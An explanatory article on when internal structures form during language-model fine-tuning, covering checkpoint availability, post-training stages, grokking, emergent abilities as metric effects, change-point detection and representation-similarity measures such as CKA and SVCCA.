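# The crystallisation of internal representations during fine-tuning

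## Fine-tuning, checkpoints and the internal structure of a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, and as the weights change, the network develops an internal structure. Some components learn to copy earlier text, some directions in its internal vectors come to correspond to recognisable properties of the input, and some layers become more important for one part of the work than for others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn": people choose the network's design, data and training rule, but not these structures. "Crystallisation" is an informal name for the process by which such a structure appears during training and then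 stays in place.

To find out when a structure appeared, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular steps of training. Most such studies have followed pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller and more specific set of data or rewards. It has been studied far less, partly because few developers publish intermediate checkpoints from it.

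### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) used a small transformer, OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers and a $d$ of 2,048. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the model as part of its open OLMo family.

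A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. If $x_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ from its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies the incoming vectors by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix maps the result back to width $d$. All the heads in a layer have the same form, so any differences in what they do must come from their learned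 weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects back down.

After the last layer $L$, the stream holds $x_L = x_0 + \sum_\ell (a_\ell + m_\ell)$, and one more matrix turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Much interpretability research relies on this additive form. Researchers can delete one term and measure how the output changes, or take $x_\ell$ from halfway up the stack and test what a small classifier can recover from it. The terms are not independent, though, because deleting $a_3$ also changes the input to every layer above the third, and those layers may then compute something different.

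### What a training step changes

Training needs a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of data $D_t$. The basic update to the weights $\theta$ at step $t$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; D_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each update moves every weight in the direction opposite to its gradient, by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Optimisers such as Adam also adjust each weight's step using averages of past gradients. A checkpoint that stores the weights without these averages is therefore enough to measure the model but not to resume training exactly.

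The update formula applies to weights, not to heads, features or circuits. A representation changes only when weights that feed into it change, so the vector at layer 10 can change a lot while layer 10's own weights barely change. The gradient for each weight also depends on the current values of the others. If a head already finds the right earlier token, later layers can reduce the loss by using that token, and gradient updates push them to do so. In fine-tuning, this dependence is present from the first step because $\theta_0$ is a pretrained model rather than a set of random numbers.

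### From pretraining to fine-tuning

The pretraining loss is the average of $-\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$ over the corpus, which for OLMo 2 1B came to 4 trillion tokens. Ai2 splits pretraining into two stages. In the second, shorter stage, called mid-training, the learning rate falls linearly to zero. According to Ashoff and Rodu, the developers ran mid-training three times from the same starting point and averaged the three sets of weights. The finished base model therefore does not lie on any single training path, which makes it harder to follow a structure continuously into fine-tuning.

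A base model continues text, but it does not reliably follow instructions and lacks safety measures. Ai2 gives these as the reasons for post-training in *Tülu 3 opens language model post-training up to more tasks* (2024). Post-training is the sequence of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant. Ai2's recipe has three stages, each with a different loss.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data to prompts with model answers, usually counting only the tokens of the answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

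$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises the rejected one's. The loss does not constrain either probability on its own, so both can fall while the loss improves.

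In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a reward determines which answers each update makes more likely. Ai2 uses RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. The model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct* gives the settings for one such run. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt, and the training method, GRPO, scored each answer against the others in its group. Ai2 took step 320 as the final model, after 573,440 answers, or 1,792 per step. In RL, unlike in the other two stages, the training data depend on the current weights. This matters for timing because two runs that drift apart slightly go on to learn from different text.

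Any of these losses can train all the weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and replaces it in the computation with

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. (Implementations usually multiply $BA$ by a constant.) Take a square matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, which has 4,194,304 entries. With $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ have 16,384 entries each, so LoRA trains 32,768 numbers, or about 0.8% of the original count. The change it can make to $W$ has rank at most 8. By convention $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins exactly where the pretrained one ended. The gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so in the first step only $B$ moves.

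Even a low-rank change to a few matrices can reorganise a model's representations. Ashoff and Rodu applied LoRA to only the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and trained it on sentences that defined every word under study as "to go to an aquarium". As they made the adaptations more aggressive, the representations of the words came closer to being equally far apart. They varied the strength of training rather than tracking a run over time, so their results don't show when in a run the reorganisation happens.

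### Which steps are public

Pythia, the standard resource for studying pretraining, is a suite of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters with 154 checkpoints each (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*). The checkpoints double in spacing from step 1 to step 512 and then come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, which makes very early events visible. The published files still need checking. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, excluded Pythia-2.8B from their analysis because some of its checkpoints held duplicate weights. A researcher who missed the duplication would see no change in a structure between two steps and might conclude that it was stable.

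*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 family comes with thousands of intermediate checkpoints. The 1B model has 267, at least one for every 1,000 steps of pretraining and mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) promises the whole "model flow", including every stage and checkpoint. However, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found no Olmo 3 checkpoints from the earliest part of pretraining, when Pythia begins to improve on grammatical word forms.

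Pythia has no post-training stages. Most developers who post-train a model publish only the finished version, sometimes with its base model, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) names Llama 3 as a typical case. Ai2 is the main exception. It made its Tülu 3 models by applying the three-stage recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1, and both *TÜLU 3* (2024) and Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* list the weights released for each stage.

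| Release | Weights at the end of each stage | Weights within a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B and 70B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | None listed |
| Tülu 3.1, 8B | A new RLVR stage only | None listed |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | None listed |
| OLMo 2, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Every 20 steps of RLVR |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero Code | RL applied directly to the base model | Separate branches for individual RL steps |

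Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B* says that Tülu 3.1 differs from Tülu 3 only in the last stage of training. In that stage, Ai2 switched the RL algorithm from PPO to GRPO and also retuned other settings, so a difference between the two models could come from the new algorithm, the new settings or both.

Comparing the weights saved at the end of each training stage can show which stage a change occurred in, but not whether the change took the first fifty steps or the whole stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* used such weights to study which stage narrows the range of text a model produces when it writes stories. In a pipeline from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT caused the largest drop. Results for the OLMo 2 models were less uniform, and the study concludes that a stage's effect depends on the recipe and the size of the model.

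The checkpoints saved within stages are also slightly unhelpful, because the model card lists none from partway through DPO, where behaviour changed more than it did during RLVR. On Ai2's own evaluations, the 32B model's average score rose from 61.7 after SFT to 68.8 after DPO and was still 68.8 after RLVR. Individual scores did move during RLVR (mathematics rose from 46.8 to 49.7, and safety fell from 91.9 to 85.9), so there are still changes to time within that stage. Some researchers fill such gaps by rerunning a stage themselves. For example, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a release on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, repeats the first 100 steps of an Olmo 3 SFT run on Ai2's data in the original order and saves the weights every 25 steps.

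### Why the last checkpoint can mislead

Checkpoints are worth studying because a finished model often doesn't show plainly what its parts are for, as Naomi Saphra argued in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that examine only the end of training, and she draws her alternative explanations from evolutionary biology. A structure in a trained network may do a job, but it may also be vestigial, like the human tailbone, a side effect that never had a function, or something another structure once needed in order to form. These can look alike at the final checkpoint, and a researcher who finds a tidy pattern will be tempted to assume it has a purpose.

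Saphra's worked example comes from fine-tuning. She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that the runs had settled in separate basins of the loss surface. A more mundane explanation fitted the finished models equally well: one cluster was an earlier stage of the other, and some runs were slow. Only intermediate checkpoints could distinguish the two explanations. Models near the centre of either cluster became more tightly connected to it as training went on, which supported the idea of basins, though some other models crossed over to the better cluster. Saphra therefore advises repeating any analysis of fine-tuning at several points, early and late. She notes that causal claims still need interventions, and that a modest claim, such as that a neuron responds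 to some property, can be made without studying the training history.

Saphra also co-wrote *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper that turns the advice into a research programme. She and her colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, whereas most now ask why it produced a given output. They propose to judge progress by whether anyone can predict a property before a training run finishes, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design a run that produces the property they want. They concede that developers under deployment pressure will keep patching finished models and often have to. Most of their successful cases come from pretraining or from small models, so their argument currently offers more reason to study fine-tuning in this way than evidence of what such study has found.

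A clear example of a misread structure is the class-selective neuron, a unit in an image classifier that responds strongly to one class of picture. Researchers found that removing these neurons from trained networks barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, although the neurons had looked like units of meaning. It was therefore unclear why networks develop them.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the answer in the course of training. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and computed for each unit

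$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean for the rest, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that responds to one class only scores close to 1, and an indifferent unit scores 0. Selectivity shot up during the first epoch throughout the network. In the early and middle layers it then fell away within a few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last block of layers it stayed high.

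They then added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. Applying the penalty from the start reduced accuracy throughout training, but when it was introduced after the first epoch, or at any of the next few, the network did about as well as one with no penalty. They conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are remnants of something that mattered at the very beginning of training.

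There is good evidence for a remnant, but weaker evidence that it was useful early in training. Even in the first epochs, removing the most selective units from the early and middle layers did less harm than removing units at random, though it did more harm than removing the most selective units later in training. A penalty strong enough to flatten the peak might also disturb a newly initialised network in some other way, and Ranadive and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Biderman and colleagues say that selective neurons proved to damage performance, which is a stronger claim than the earlier result, as Ranadive and colleagues report it, that selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. All of these networks were image classifiers, so the evidence doesn't show whether language models carry similar remnants.

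In this experiment, the peak rose within one epoch and had largely disappeared by the fifth, so saving checkpoints only every five epochs would have missed most of it.

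## What it means for a structure to emerge at a given time

A researcher could reasonably date the emergence of class-selective neurons to the training step when their selectivity first rose, when it peaked or when it settled. Any claim about when a structure emerged therefore needs a measure and a rule for choosing a step based on it.

The word "crystallisation" isn't a settled technical term, and some recent papers use it for something other than the emergence of a structure during training. *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F₂* (Miyashita, 2026) defines a "Semantic Crystallisation" score for each layer of a finished model. The score compares how well the layer's activations satisfy relations such as "an eagle is a bird" with a random baseline. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) uses "terminal crystallization" for a pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early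 OpenAI model with 12 layers. In the last layer's MLP, a few neurons fire on almost exactly the same tokens (the closest pair has an overlap of 0.998, where 1 is perfect). The highest overlap in any other layer is 0.384.

Both papers describe change across depth. A measure of structure can depend on the layer $\ell$ and the training step $t$, so one can write it $M(\ell, t)$. Miyashita and Balogh fix $t$ at the end of training and vary $\ell$, while studying crystallisation during fine-tuning means fixing $\ell$ and varying $t$. The two are easy to confuse (Balogh calls the sequence of layers a "developmental arc"), but a structure in layer 11 may well form earlier during training than one in layer 3. Miyashita's score also changes when the same model receives a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's text), even though the model's weights stay the same.

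### Onset, midpoint and stabilisation

Take one layer and one measure, $M(t)$. Let $M_0$ be its baseline, $M_T$ its value at the last checkpoint, and suppose that it rises. Three dates then describe the rise:

- Onset is the first step at which $M(t) - M_0$ exceeds a tolerance $\delta$ and stays above it for the next few checkpoints. The tolerance should be larger than the measure's ordinary noise.
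- The midpoint is the first step at which $M(t) \geq (M_0 + M_T)/2$.
- Stabilisation is the first step after which $|M(t) - M_T|$ never again exceeds a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of $|M_T - M_0|$.

Suppose that the measure follows an S-shaped curve,

$$M(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t-c)/w}},$$

with its centre $c$ at step 1,000 and a width $w$ of 50 steps. With tolerances of 5%, onset falls at step 853 and stabilisation at step 1,147. If the tolerance for onset is 20%, onset moves to step 931, although nothing about the training run has changed. The midpoint stays at 1,000 in both cases, which makes it the safest date for comparing two structures that rise in a similar way. It is less useful for early warning, since half the change has already happened.

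The spacing between checkpoints limits all three. If a developer saves this run every 500 steps, the measure is 0 at step 500, 0.5 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 1,500. Those values are as consistent with a gradual rise over a thousand steps as with a jump.

In fine-tuning, two researchers could correctly report different onsets for the same structure if they chose different baselines. If the baseline is the pretrained model's value, onset is the step at which fine-tuning begins to change the measure, but if it is an untrained network's value, onset may lie far back in pretraining. $M_T$ is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on when the developer stopped the run.

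### Four dates for one structure

The date at which a structure emerges depends on what the curve measures as well as on the rule for reading it. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, at every checkpoint. The structure becomes decodable at the step where the probe first succeeds. To find out when the model begins to use the structure, the researcher has to delete or alter it at each checkpoint and record when the output first gets worse. A third date is when the model's unaided answers first show the ability. The structure may keep changing after that, so the date at which it stops changing is a fourth.

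These dates often differ. A property can be decodable long before anything downstream depends on it. The measured order can also be reversed if the model encodes a property in a form that a simple probe cannot read, so a late decoding date may reflect a weak probe. Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which structure came before behaviour. In masked language models, which fill in missing words, attention patterns that follow syntax appeared before scores on a grammar benchmark improved. In a study of factual knowledge, the attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in performance, before it improved rapidly.

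The date when a structure stabilises depends on which aspect of it has to stay the same. According to Barez and colleagues, the direction that represents a feature can keep drifting after the feature's meaning is established, and an algorithm can persist while different components take over carrying it out. A test of what the feature responds to would then give an earlier date than a test of its direction, and a test of the algorithm's output could show stability while the attention heads that implement it are still changing.

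When a model is fine-tuned, the four dates may fall in different phases of training. A property can be decodable from the pretrained model at step 0 of fine-tuning, even though the model only begins to use it at step 300. The model's behaviour would then change during fine-tuning, although the representation formed during pretraining.

### Grokking: a gradual circuit and a sudden score

The best-measured gap between when a structure forms inside a network and when it shows in behaviour comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, fails on new data for a long time and then learns to generalise. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the count restarts at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7). They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and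 the rest for testing. The model soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

They next worked out what the finished network computes. It turns each input into angles, using frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and its embedding matrix supplies the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The attention and MLP layers combine these, through the usual trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. The output matrix then scores each candidate answer $c$ by a weighted sum of terms

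$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which all reach their maximum when $c$ is the correct sum. This network relied on five frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output raised the loss considerably, and removing other frequencies did no harm.

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to build two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output scores. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. If the model has merely memorised the pairs, removing a few frequencies should hardly affect its performance on them.

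| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Excluded loss, which measures how much the model uses the circuit, began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. The model was therefore already relying on the circuit for its training pairs while it still failed on new ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution, which adds noise that obscures the circuit's answer on unseen pairs. Because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights, weight decay, which constantly shrinks weights during training, eventually favours it and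 removes the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks did not grok on this task.

The result is strong evidence that a sudden behavioural change does not require a sudden internal one. It is a weaker model for monitoring a live run, because Nanda and colleagues had to examine the finished network to find out which five frequencies mattered. Nobody could have computed either measure at epoch 5,000 without already knowing the outcome. They acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and could not have predicted when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining, where a model trains on far more data and repeats it far less.

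### In-context learning that fades

A progress measure built from the final network also cannot detect a structure that formed and then disappeared. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case in transformers trained on synthetic data. The models could solve the task either by in-context learning, which means working it out from examples in the prompt, or by in-weights learning, which means answering from associations stored in the weights. In-context learning emerged first, then gave way to in-weights learning, and the training loss kept falling throughout.

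Researchers had mostly assumed that in-context learning would persist once it appeared. When it later disappears, as it does here, someone looking only at the final checkpoint would conclude that it had never formed, and would not see the change in the loss curve. The earlier definitions also fail, because $M_T$ returns close to $M_0$ and the midpoint between them is not meaningful. For a transient structure, it makes more sense to report the onset, the peak and the step at which the measure returns to baseline.

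Singh and colleagues saw the effect across a range of model sizes and datasets, but always with data built to make both strategies viable. Their experiments don't measure how often a language model trained on ordinary text swaps strategies in this way. Still, the result is enough to show that a structure's first appearance doesn't prove it has crystallised, and that later checkpoints are needed to establish whether it stayed.

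### When the metric supplies the jump

Sometimes the abruptness comes from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about "emergent abilities", skills that small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and that a grader gives credit only if all $L$ tokens are right. If errors are independent,

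$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^L.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the published curves well. They were comparing models of different sizes. The same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one run:

| Checkpoint | Per-token accuracy | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
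| B | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Between A and B, per-token accuracy rises by 0.10 and ten-token exact match by 0.24. Between C and D, per-token accuracy rises by only 0.04, but exact match rises by 0.30. The apparent date of emergence also depends on answer length. Exact match passes one half when $p$ reaches 0.933 for ten-token answers, but only at 0.986 for fifty-token answers, so the same training history yields a later "emergence" on a benchmark with longer answers. Small test sets add to the distortion, because at $p = 0.5$ a model would get about one ten-token answer in a thousand right and would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

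Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to appear suddenly on longer answers. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, improvement was smooth. Using larger test sets, they also found that even the small models scored above chance. They then examined claims of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% rested on two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by replacing the average reconstruction error with the share of images whose error fell below a cutoff.

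That last trick is general. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, writes a binary benchmark as $A = P(Z > \tau)$, where $Z$ is an underlying score and $\tau$ a pass mark. $A$ can jump even when $Z$ rises gradually past $\tau$. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends using a continuous score where possible, plotting separate curves for easy and hard questions, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

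Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have real emergent abilities, and later work has found sharp changes that a smoother metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Both metrics, like accuracy, began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to a different kind of evidence, which is that repeated runs with different random seeds can fall into two groups with no continuum between them. Barez and colleagues list further cases in per-example losses and in internal representations.

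I think the exam result is only limited evidence about timing, because it relates performance to loss, not to training steps. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a change in performance that looks sharp when plotted against one can look gradual when plotted against the other. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the definition that came out of this work, which calls an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition doesn't require the change to be abrupt.

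A continuous metric can also be misleading. The function $p^{10}$ is continuous, but it turns a steady improvement in $p$ into a late rise. Grokking presents the opposite problem, because test loss is continuous and really does drop suddenly, although the underlying circuit has grown gradually. Changing the metric can therefore show whether a jump depends on the scoring, but only internal measurements can show whether a mechanism changed at the same time. Internal measurements may also conflict, because gradual changes in many heads can add up to a sharp overall change.

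### Sudden changes inside a smooth loss

Averaging can also hide real jumps. If a model learns hundreds of skills, each quickly but at a different step, the total loss will decline almost smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed POLCA to recover the separate events. It splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in weight space.

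The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At successive checkpoints, POLCA picks out directions in which the loss curves most steeply, then discards those along which average loss does not fall over the run. For an example $x$ and a unit direction $b$, the change in loss between two checkpoints due to movement along $b$ is approximately

$$g_b(x,t)\; s_b(t),$$

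plus a correction for curvature. Here $g_b(x,t)$ is the slope of the example's loss along $b$ at checkpoint $t$ (the component of its gradient in that direction), and $s_b(t)$ is how far the weights moved that way before the next checkpoint. Adding up these changes gives each example a loss curve for each direction, and a clustering algorithm groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

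Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Ordinary loss curves were enough to separate the digit positions, which the model learns at different times. They did not help find the skill of carrying a one, since only 51% of the tokens in the best cluster involved a carry. The best cluster reached 97% with POLCA and 79% with an older method that divides the loss among individual weights. Some of POLCA's advantage over ordinary loss curves may come from having more clusters to choose the best from, since it clusters the examples separately for each direction.

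They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Many of the resulting clusters matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and some curves changed suddenly while the full loss for the same tokens remained smooth. These findings suggest that a flat or gently falling loss is poor evidence that nothing is changing inside the model. But the models were very small and trained from scratch, and POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive Hessian calculations, so applying it to the fine-tuning of a large model would take further work.

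### Finding change points

The simplest way to locate a transition is to look for a bump in the derivative of the total loss, which will miss most events for the reason just given. A curve for one capability is more sensitive. Given such a curve, a researcher can split it at each possible step, fit a constant to either side, and choose the split that leaves the smallest squared error. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead look for the point of greatest acceleration,

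$$\arg\max_t \; \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

For a measure $f$ that rises with learning, this marks the start of the rise. For a loss, which falls, we have to reverse the sign, or the formula marks the point where the fall levels off.

Both methods return an answer whether or not a transition took place. For example, a straight ramp still has a best split, and a flat but noisy line still has a point of greatest acceleration. In the addition experiment, 35.5% of POLCA's clusters had their average breakthrough after step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off, compared with none for ordinary loss curves. The plotted curves are better evidence of how sharp the breakthroughs were, because this percentage only measures when they happened.

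Unequal gaps between checkpoints can create a false transition too. Pythia's checkpoints include steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. A measure that rises by one unit per step gains 256, 488 and then 1,000 units between these checkpoints. Someone who applied the acceleration formula as if the checkpoints were evenly spaced would find a break at step 1,000, even though the measure rises at a constant rate.

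A hidden Markov model uses several measures at once. It assumes that at each checkpoint the run is in one of $K$ unobserved states $z_t$, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each state produces its own typical range of measurements $m_t$:

$$P(z, m) = P(z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(m_t \mid z_t).$$

Fitting the model yields a likely sequence of states, and a step where the state changes is a candidate transition. Barez and colleagues report that Hu and colleagues applied this idea to training runs in 2023 and divided each run into discrete phases. Researchers don't have to guess in advance which structure will appear. But the method assumes discrete states, so it will also divide a slow, steady drift into phases. Researchers can then intervene on the checkpoints on either side of a boundary to test whether the network began to compute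 something differently.

Researchers can also check the result by repeating the run with other seeds, as long as they date the structure's emergence in each run before averaging. If five runs each jump at a different step, their average is smooth, and a date read from it may match none of them.

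## Measuring how representations change between checkpoints

Every method for finding change points starts from a curve, which is computed by comparing a model's activations at different checkpoints. This comparison is difficult because training can change the coordinates in which a model holds information. For example, if we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation), and every matrix that reads from the stream by $Q^{-1}$, almost every number in every activation vector changes, but the model's outputs stay the same, leaving aside the rescaling steps.

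A feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another, and a probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another. Barez and colleagues call this the correspondence problem. It is initially milder in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the two models being compared are identical at step 0 and so have the same coordinates. The models diverge as training continues, so a method that ignores the problem may work for the first hundred steps but fail by the thousandth.

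### Similarity scores

One way around the problem is to compare how two checkpoints arrange the same inputs, whatever coordinates they use. We run $n$ tokens through both checkpoints and record one layer's activations as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first finds the directions of greatest variance in each matrix and keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the total, because many of the remaining directions are mostly noise. Canonical correlation analysis then finds pairs of directions, one from each model, whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. The SVCCA score is the average of those correlations. Raghu and colleagues compared a network's layers during training with its layers at the end, so a layer's stabilisation date is the step at which its score levels off near 1. If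 the reference is the pretrained model instead, the score starts at 1 and falls, and the first clear drop is an onset.

Many later studies use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). After subtracting each column's mean,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

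where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, or scaling all of it by one factor, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, which, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out, is the main difference from SVCCA. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) applies CKA to fine-tuning by comparing the pretrained model with a checkpoint from the end of each epoch, and treats a fall in the score as drift away from pretraining.

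A score near 1 is much weaker evidence than a fall. Take a centred representation with two orthogonal columns whose squared lengths are 100 and 1. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves the first column alone and replaces the second with a new one of the same length, orthogonal to both of the old ones. Then $Y^\top X$ has a single nonzero entry, 100, and $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F$ and $\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F$ both equal $\sqrt{100^2+1^2}$, so

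$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001} \approx 0.9999.$$

Half of the representation's dimensions are entirely new, and CKA has moved by one part in ten thousand. SVCCA does no better here. The first column holds 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so the first step discards the second column and the score is exactly 1. (Without that step, the two correlations would be 1 and 0, and the average would be 0.5.)

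The squaring in CKA's formula gives high-variance components more weight. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that the effect on CKA of changing one principal component grows with the square of that component's variance. In a test on image classifiers in *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024), CKA was the least sensitive of three measures to the removal of high-variance components. The squaring especially affects language models because a few of their channels have very large activations. *LastOPD* (2026) reports that the largest channel in each of five models had an average absolute activation 32 to 83 times that of the median channel. If such a channel is nearly constant, centring removes it, but if it varies in proportion to its size, its variance is at least a thousand times the median channel's and CKA measures little else. *LastOPD*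 therefore also computes CKA without the top 1% of channels.

Using too few tokens also inflates CKA. For two unrelated matrices of random noise with $n$ rows (one per token) and $d$ columns, the expected score is roughly $d/(d+n)$. With $d = 2{,}048$, as in OLMo 2 1B, these matrices would score about 0.95 on 100 tokens and 0.02 on 100,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and a debiased estimate is safer when tokens are scarce.

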